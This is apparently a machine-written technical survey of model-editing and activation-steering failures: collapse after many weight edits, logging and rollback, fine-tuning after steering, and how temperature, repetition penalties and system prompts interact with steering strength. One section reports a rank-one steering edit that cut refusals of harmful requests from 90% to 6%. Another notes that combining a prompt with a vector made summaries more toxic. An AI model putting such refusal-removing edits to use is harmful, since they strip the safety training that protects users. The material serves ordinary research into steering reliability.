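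The two explanations are compatible. A rank-one edit has one non-zero singular value, equal to its norm. Once that value exceeds the original matrix's largest singular value, the edit is likely to become the strongest direction in the edited matrix. Norm growth would then damage the original dominant directions by displacing them, while many smaller edits could rotate them without much growth. Recording both the norm and the rotation in an anchored series would help separate the causes. If the directions still rotated before the anchored model collapsed, that would support Zhang and colleagues' account.

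The number of edits a model can take before it collapses differs between studies. MEMIT reached the collapse threshold after 400 edits in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but Zhang and colleagues saw stable performance until about 1,000 with the same model and the same collection of facts. One clear difference is that Liu and colleagues changed the weights after every fact, while Zhang and colleagues inserted 100 at a time. A limit on the number of facts therefore applies only to the way of inserting them that was tested.

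### What to log, and when to roll back

Some warning signs are available before the model answers a single question, because the editor computes them anyway. Benz and colleagues display the denominator, the update norm and the perplexity after each edit for this purpose. A longer series also needs measurements that reveal gradual drift:

| What to record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Denominator and norm of each update | Far outside the range of trial edits on the same model |
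| Length of each new value, divided by τ | A steady rise |
| ‖W_n‖ / ‖W_0‖ | Steady growth on a logarithmic scale |
| ‖W_n − W_0‖ / ‖W_0‖ | Growth while the norm itself stays flat |
| Perplexity on fixed text, including text about edited subjects | A jump after one edit, or a slow rise |
| Earlier edits and neighbouring facts | Scores falling towards 50% |
| A few long answers | Loops, or answers that ignore the prompt |

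None of these has a validated threshold for rolling back. For single updates, a reasonable starting point is to reject any whose norm is more than ten times the median of 100 trial edits. The China edit's norm was about 1,000 times the usual size, far above this limit. For gradual growth, extrapolating the logarithm of the norm ratio can give advance warning. If the ratio is 1.05 after 10 edits and growth continues at that rate, it will reach 2 after about 142 edits. An operator can then stop, or switch to an anchored method, before output quality changes.

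The operator should set the perplexity limit before the series starts and compare each edited model with the unedited one. Comparing it only with the previous model would miss a slow decline. For example, a rise of 0.5% per edit compounds to a 12-fold increase in perplexity after 500 edits.

Rolling back a bad update should mean restoring a saved copy of the matrix, not subtracting the update. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If an update is 1,000 times as large as a weight, rounding erases the weight's original value, and subtraction can't recover it. Subtraction can also alter facts inserted by later edits, because those edits were calculated from a matrix that included the bad update. It is safer to restore the last good copy and redo the later edits.

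Perplexity on 50 sentences is quick enough to check after every edit, while benchmarks and long answers can be checked after every hundredth. If one of these checks fails, the intermediate models can be rebuilt from the saved copy and the logged updates. A binary search over those models finds the edit where the failure began in about seven tests, provided that the failure persists once it has appeared.

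### Whether later fine-tuning reverses an edit

Fine-tuning an edited model can bring back its old behaviour while leaving the edit in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their edits build steering into every matrix that writes to the residual stream. To suppress a behaviour with unit direction d, they use

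W′ = W − α d dᵀW

and to amplify it they change the minus sign to a plus. Each change is a rank-one edit that always writes along d. At α = 1, the first formula removes everything that the matrix writes in that direction, and the second doubles it. In preliminary tests, doubling the direction for short answers in all layers produced degenerate text, so Glass and colleagues chose a separate strength for each layer that shortened answers with as little KL divergence as possible. The same α that is safe for removal can therefore be excessive for amplification.

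They then trained the edited models further, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a reward model rates highly. These are the averages over the five models:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of brief answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After training on example answers | 61% | 68.6 |
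| After RLHF | 7% | 59.4 |

Training on examples restored most of the refusals, although only about 0.1% of the examples contained one. Answers stayed short in the three Llama models but returned to their original length in SOLAR-10.7B. The RLHF runs may have had a different effect because their data used different prompts and contained no refusals for the model to imitate.

The edit itself hardly changed. Glass and colleagues found that an average of 0.4% of the original weight along d came back, with a maximum of 0.79%. The models had learned to refuse again in some other way. Checking the weights would therefore show that the edit was intact even though the model no longer behaved as intended, so the behaviour needs testing again after any further training.

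These experiments concern steering built into the weights, and edits that insert facts may behave differently. They also did not test whether fine-tuning repairs a model that has collapsed. The model might learn to compensate for the damage, but if the edit stays in the weights, as it did here, inputs unlike the training data could still trigger the failure. Restoring a saved copy of the original weights removes the edit.

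## Whether sampling temperature or a system prompt repairs the output

A higher sampling temperature can stop a model from repeating itself, but it can't restore the influence of a prompt that no longer affects the model's predictions. A system prompt can produce part of the effect intended from a steering vector, so a smaller steering strength α is enough. If α is still too high, adding a system prompt recovers only some of the lost quality.

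### What temperature does to the probabilities

Temperature is a number T by which the sampling program divides every logit before applying the softmax:

p(z) = exp(y_z / T) / Σ exp(y_z′ / T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower T concentrates probability on the top tokens, and a higher T spreads it more evenly. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that sampling happens after the model has computed its final logits, whereas prompts and steering vectors change the computation that produces them.

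It might seem that a high temperature could offset a high α. In the simplified model from the theory of steering strength, where the logits are linear in α, dividing by T gives

[log p(z | c) + αM(z)] / T

apart from a constant that is the same for every token. The temperature weakens the prompt's contribution and the vector's contribution by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change. In the two-dimensional example with the tokens joy, Paris and Rome, joy and Paris are equally likely after the French question at α = 3, and they stay equally likely at every temperature. Lowering α to 2 would make Paris about twice as likely as joy.

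At very large strengths, changing the temperature cannot make the output depend on the prompt again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits then become the same for every prompt, and dividing them by the same temperature keeps them the same. The table continues the example, where S, from the prompt-swap test, measures how much the predictions still depend on the question.

| T | Joy, no limit on α | Paris, French question, α = 30 | Paris, Italian question, α = 30 | S, α = 30 |
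|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.0033 |

In the limit, temperature 2 lowers the probability of "joy" from 0.89 to 0.67 for both questions. At α = 30, the same temperature makes the correct answer to the French question almost three times as likely, but the probability of the wrong answer, Rome, rises by a larger factor, from 0.04 to 0.14. This happens because temperature 2 halves the remaining log-odds between the two cities from 0.56 to 0.28. No temperature raises S above about 0.0044, compared with 0.63 for the unsteered model at T = 1.

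### Whether sampling can break a loop

Temperature has more effect on repetition, because a loop continues only while the sampler keeps picking the repeated token. If that token has a probability of 0.96 at each step at T = 1, and there is one alternative, the loop continues for another 20 tokens 44% of the time. At T = 2 the token's probability falls to 0.83, and the loop continues that long only 2% of the time. The quality of the text after the loop depends on the alternative tokens, and raising the temperature does not change which tokens those are.

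Raising the temperature can also remove loops without removing their cause in unsteered reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperatures, and small models trained to imitate a larger one looped far more than the larger one did. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than the larger one. In an artificial graph problem, a higher temperature also improved accuracy, but the model still gave too little probability to the step that would have made progress.

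The closest test on steered models is in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, which steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards particular verb tenses and aspects. The main experiments always took the most probable token. A follow-up used top-p sampling at temperature 0.7, which didn't consistently change the share of degenerate answers or the share that were sound and had the intended grammar. The researchers conclude that the decoding method alone can't prevent the degeneration that steering causes. This is a limited test of temperature, since 0.7 still favours the top tokens more than the model's own probabilities do.

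*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 in a steered Qwen model, but its intervention was meant to make answers more varied, and the experiment did not test excessive strength. No published experiment appears to vary temperature and α together past the point where the output breaks down. Such an experiment would need temperatures above 1. It would also have to measure both repetition and dependence on the prompt, because the example above suggests that the output could become less repetitive and still ignore the prompt.

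*LLM Social Simulations* warns that raising the temperature can make text less coherent, because the model picks unlikely tokens more often. If a model's steered output already contains stray symbols, a higher temperature would probably produce more of them.

### Less repetition without a change of temperature

*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that repetition depends on which tokens rank highest, and not only on how sharply the probabilities favour them. It studies hyperfitting, which is training a model on a small set of texts until it predicts them almost perfectly. Carlsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that hyperfitting made greedy output (text made by always taking the most probable token) more varied and less repetitive, although such training would be expected to ruin the model. Hyperfitted models are also very confident, so the improvement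 might have been equivalent to lowering the temperature, and *Beyond Temperature* tested that explanation.

They trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2,000 texts for 260 passes. They then lowered the original model's temperature in each context until its probabilities were as concentrated as the hyperfitted model's, which took a temperature of about 0.59. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. These are averages over 30 texts of 256 tokens:

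| Measure | Original, T = 1 | Original, T ≈ 0.59 | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Repeated word pairs | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Same top token as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57% |

Matching the entropy had almost no effect on repetition. This was nearly inevitable for greedy decoding, because temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. The more informative finding is that the hyperfitted model's top token differed from the original model's in 43% of steps. In a separate count, about 13% of its choices were outside the original model's ten most probable tokens.

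Li and colleagues lowered the temperature but never tested one above 1, so their experiment doesn't show that sampling is useless against loops. In another comparison, they used min-p sampling, which draws at random from all tokens at least a set fraction as likely as the top one. According to their conference slides, this cut the share of repeated word pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B from 0.71 to between 0.30 and 0.35 without changing the model. Hyperfitting reduced it further, to between 0.12 and 0.17.

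One of Li and colleagues' controls is closer to steering, which in the simplified theory also adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. They took the 500 tokens whose rank had improved most through hyperfitting, computed the average change in their logits, and added a multiple of that change to the original model's logits in every context. At a multiple of 0.5, the share of repeated word pairs rose from 0.59 to 0.71, even though the added values came from a model that repeats itself less. At a multiple of 0.01, the increase from 0.588 to 0.609 was no larger than the standard error, although Li and colleagues describe it as harmful. The results at large multiples are better evidence that adding the same amounts to the logits in every context can cause repetition, even when this favours words from a more varied vocabulary.

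The study fine-tuned models that hadn't been damaged by overly strong steering, so it doesn't establish that hyperfitting would repair one that had. The method is also inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it barely changed the share of repeated word pairs (from 0.66 to 0.65), while training small LoRA updates in only the last five layers reduced it to 0.21. These figures measure only variety, not whether the text made sense.

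In that study, perplexity on unseen human text rose more than tenfold during hyperfitting, while the variety of the generated text roughly doubled. A limit on perplexity, one of the earlier checks, would have rejected a model that had become less repetitive. A rise in perplexity is therefore a reason to examine the generated text, but not sufficient proof that the text is worse.

### Top-p and repetition penalties

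Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Both remove very unlikely tokens, which limits the incoherence that a high temperature causes. Like temperature, they don't change the ranking of the remaining tokens, and they can make repetition worse when one token has most of the probability. In the example at α = 30, a top-p setting of 0.8 keeps only the token joy for either question, so the program prints joy every time and the small remaining difference between the answers to the two questions disappears.

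Unlike temperature, a repetition penalty can change the ranking of tokens. The common version takes each token that has already appeared and divides its logit by a constant if the logit is positive, or multiplies it by that constant if it is negative. With a constant of 1.45, a logit of 20 becomes 13.8, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about 500. That is usually enough to stop a loop of single words. But the penalty depends only on which tokens have appeared, so it doesn't restore any information about the user's request.

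In a model steered strongly towards joy, blocking "happiness" would shift probability to "ecstatic", and blocking that would shift it to "laughter". The output would become a list of different words for joy, which would pass a test for repeated n-grams but still ignore the prompt. A strong repetition penalty also interferes with normal text, which has to repeat names, common words and, in code, variable names.

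Some steering studies routinely use repetition penalties. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) generated steered sentences at temperature 0.95 with a top-p of 0.85, and used a repetition penalty of 1.45 to suppress the loops that steering can cause. Automatic filters then screened the sentences for length, near-duplicates and formatting errors, and human raters judged the coherence of 80 of them. This is a sensible way to produce readable sentences, but the coherence ratings reflect the steering, penalty and filters together, and are likely higher than ratings of the raw output would have been.

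*Steering by Influence* (2026) used a penalty of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.3, and stopped after 32 tokens. With a top-p of 0.3, the program always picks the top token if its probability is 30% or more, so the sampling was less random than it would be with a temperature of 1.0 alone. A loop also has little room to develop in 32 tokens. These settings may suit a comparison of methods for reducing toxicity, but a range of usable intervention strengths measured with them could be too wide for longer answers generated without a penalty.

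Anyone who plans to use a repetition penalty in a finished system should test the chosen intervention strength, α, with and without it. If the answers are coherent only with the penalty, α is probably close to the level at which the output breaks down, and the penalty is hiding the repetition.

### How examples in the prompt and a steering vector add up

Unlike sampling settings, prompts change the logits themselves, and at moderate strengths their effect combines with that of steering in a simple way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* for five personas, such as a narcissistic one and one that believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they showed the model 1,000 statements and asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say something like that. They included 0 to 128 earlier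 questions in the prompt, with answers that fitted the persona, and added a steering vector for the same persona at strengths from −10 to 10.

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, that the persona applies or that it doesn't. Each example in the prompt is evidence for the persona, while steering changes how likely the persona was before any evidence. In Bayesian statistics, both effects add up in log-odds:

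log-odds of the persona = aα + b + γN^(1 − κ)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds without examples or steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering strength. The constants γ and κ describe how much the examples contribute and how quickly each additional example adds less. Converting log-odds to probabilities gives S-shaped curves, so a small change in α or N can move the model from mostly rejecting the persona to mostly adopting it.

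The formula also gives the number of examples at which the two hypotheses are equally likely:

N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − κ))

With invented constants a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the model needs 36 examples without steering, 16 at α = 1 and 4 at α = 2. At α = −1, the vector pushes against the persona, but 64 examples are enough to overcome it. Within this range, a prompt and a vector can replace or cancel each other.

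Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants while holding out a few neighbouring strengths at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted probabilities for the held-out strengths correlated with the actual ones at 0.98, and the correlations were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. However, the fits covered only 29 of the 33 strengths tested, apparently leaving out the four largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula held at strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two.

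The experiment used long series of examples, while a system prompt is usually a short instruction. An instruction may well shift the log-odds in the same way, but N has no clear meaning for an instruction, so the formula doesn't predict the size of the shift.

### Why a prompt loses its effect at large strengths

Bigelow and colleagues found that beyond that range, the probability of the answer that fits the persona moved towards 0.5, even with very long prompts. They attribute this to the steering vector pushing the activations out of the region where the model represents the persona as a direction.

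A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model is undecided about every question, or that it gives the same answer whatever the statement says. The answer that fits the persona is yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model that always said yes, or always said no, would fit the persona exactly half the time. This is the result expected in the prompt-independent limit, whichever answer the vector favours.

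The additive formula has no way to represent this. It treats the contribution of the examples as the same size at every α, so enough examples could overcome any vector. The two-dimensional example, which includes normalisation, shows what happens instead. Suppose a better prompt doubles the signal for Paris, moving the unsteered state from (0, 3) to (0, 6):

| α | Paris, original prompt | Paris, doubled signal |
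|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.071 | 0.095 |

Because RMSNorm keeps only the direction of the state, doubling the prompt's signal has exactly the same effect as halving α. This helps a lot at α = 3, but at α = 30 it is equivalent to steering at α = 15, which is still far too strong. The signal would have to be ten times as large to bring the probability of "Paris" back to 0.50.

A longer or more emphatic system prompt is unlikely to repair the output of a real model. Attention averages over earlier positions, so repeating an instruction ten times doesn't make its contribution ten times as large. Steering the prompt's tokens would also distort the instruction.

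### Prompting and automatic steering on the same questions

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt, steering and the two combined on the same questions. The steering was done with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The tool takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that behaviour, and finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them. It then chooses values for those features, so the user doesn't have to pick a strength.

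The test covered 14 behaviours, from humorous and concise to misleading, and 171 questions from MMLU, three for each of its 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B had to reason in writing before they chose an answer. They received either the question alone (the control), the question with a request for the behaviour, the question with Auto Steer applied, or the question with both. Each model produced 9,576 answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and the coherence of each answer from 1 to 5. An answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong.

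| Model | Measure | Control | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The prompt alone did not reduce coherence or accuracy, but it changed behaviour very little, especially in the larger model. Auto Steer changed behaviour more but did much more damage. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance, which is reasonable for someone who needs correct answers. At these settings, neither method would satisfy someone who needs the behaviour itself.

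The averages also combine very different cases. Answers to academic questions are already professional and analytical, so steering towards those traits added little. Steering towards traits that the control answers lacked produced the largest effects and the largest losses. With Auto Steer set to "humorous", Llama 8B answered 32% of the questions correctly and had a coherence score of 1.4.

The last column comes closest to testing whether a prompt can repair the output of an over-steered model, because it adds a prompt to steering that already does serious damage. In Llama 8B, the prompt recovered 37% of the accuracy and 12% of the coherence lost under Auto Steer. In Llama 70B, where the damage was smaller, it recovered 46% of the accuracy and 49% of the coherence. For the "educational" behaviour in Llama 8B, accuracy rose from 25% to 51%. The paper's text reports a worse result for the larger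 model, giving a median coherence of about 2 for the combination in both models. That can't be right for Llama 70B, since a median of 2 on this scale would keep the average at or below 3.5.

The prompt helped, but Llama 8B's text would still fall between minimal and variable coherence on the rating scale. The prompt was written to produce the behaviour rather than a clear answer to the question, so one written to repair the output might do better. Part of the gain in accuracy could come from more answers having the required tag.

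It is also unclear from this benchmark whether the effects of steering and prompting add up. Combining them had the strongest effect on behaviour in Llama 8B, but in Llama 70B the combination had less effect than Auto Steer alone. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. Testing a range of strengths might have found a lower one at which steering with a prompt beat the prompt alone without much damage to the output.

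### Using a prompt to lower the strength

The evidence that a prompt can replace some of an intervention's strength is better than the evidence that it can repair output that a strong intervention has degraded. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific articles. They used steering vectors to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty of the summaries, and in some runs they also requested the same quality in the prompt.

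In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt combined with the vector at strength α = ±0.5 shifted average sentiment about as much as the vector alone did at α = ±1.5. If the damage grows with α², as the theory predicts for small strengths, cutting the strength to a third would reduce the damage from the vector to a ninth. Prompting alone had a negligible effect on summary quality.

Adding a prompt helped less at larger strengths. Above |α| = 2, quality fell substantially in every model Braun and colleagues tested at those strengths. The summaries first contained invented facts that suited the intended trait, and then repeated words associated with it. A fluency check can miss the invented facts, because a summary containing them can still read well. Larger models tolerated high strengths better.

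Adding a prompt to steering can also produce effects that neither method achieves alone without damaging the text. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, only the combination made summaries much more toxic at moderate strengths. Safety training had limited the vector's effect until α was so high that the text became incoherent. The prompt therefore widened the usable range of α in this case, although most developers would want to prevent this result.

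In *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (2025), Louapre used a steering vector to try to make Llama 3.1 8B mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, but a system prompt that required a reference to the tower did better overall than the best version of steering. The best steering strength, α, was about half the typical magnitude of the activations, but the usable range was narrow and varied with the question. When asked who it was, the model gave a good answer in character at α = 8 and repetitive gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 and mentioned the tower clearly at α = 11.

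*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at imitating public figures. Steered output was also less coherent, with an average score of 49 compared with about 88 for prompting, and it often drifted from what the user had asked.

### Using a prompt to rescue a model

A model can sometimes recover on its own while the steering vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards content unrelated to the task. Some answers broke off with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and then returned to the question. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. Meta-prompting, or giving the model instructions on how to approach its answer, made such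 recoveries more common, as did fine-tuning on examples of self-correction.

This is direct evidence that a prompt can counteract a vector that is pulling the answer off topic. A prompt can do this only while the model still represents the question well enough to detect the mismatch, so it can't work near the point where the output no longer depends on the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also note that a model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering. A prompt that encourages self-correction could therefore weaken the vector's intended effect.

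If a weight edit is faulty, a system prompt might make the output worse. The mismatched keys in the original ROME code can make an edit's effect enormous when other text, such as a system prompt, comes before the subject. An edit that passed a test without a system prompt could break the model once a developer adds one. This prediction comes from the edit's formula, not from an experiment, but it is easy to check by running the same test prompts with and without the system prompt.

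### An order of repairs

Since sampling settings mostly treat the symptoms, it makes sense to leave them until last:

1. **Find out what is broken.** Generate answers with the repetition penalty off, and run the prompt-swap test. If the predictions hardly depend on the prompt any more, neither sampling settings nor a better prompt will help much. Also run the unmodified model with the same settings, since some models loop at low temperatures without any intervention.
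2. **Lower α.** This is the only repair that reliably gives the prompt more influence relative to the vector. For a weight edit without an adjustable strength, restore the saved weights.
3. **Ask for the behaviour in the system prompt.** If the effect is too weak at the lower strength, add the request and repeat the sweep, starting from α = 0. If the prompt is enough at α = 0, drop the vector. For Gemma 3 12B and sentiment, the strength needed with a prompt was about a third of the strength needed without one, which is a reasonable first guess elsewhere.
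4. **Change the intervention.** If the prompt and a safe strength together still aren't enough, build the vector from more examples, try another layer, leave the prompt's tokens unsteered or use a method that adjusts the strength at each token.
5. **Adjust the sampling.** If occasional loops remain in answers that are otherwise relevant, raise the temperature slightly and use top-p to exclude very unlikely tokens. Add a mild repetition penalty only if that fails. Then read a sample of long answers, because the repetition rate will no longer give a fair picture of how well the model is working.
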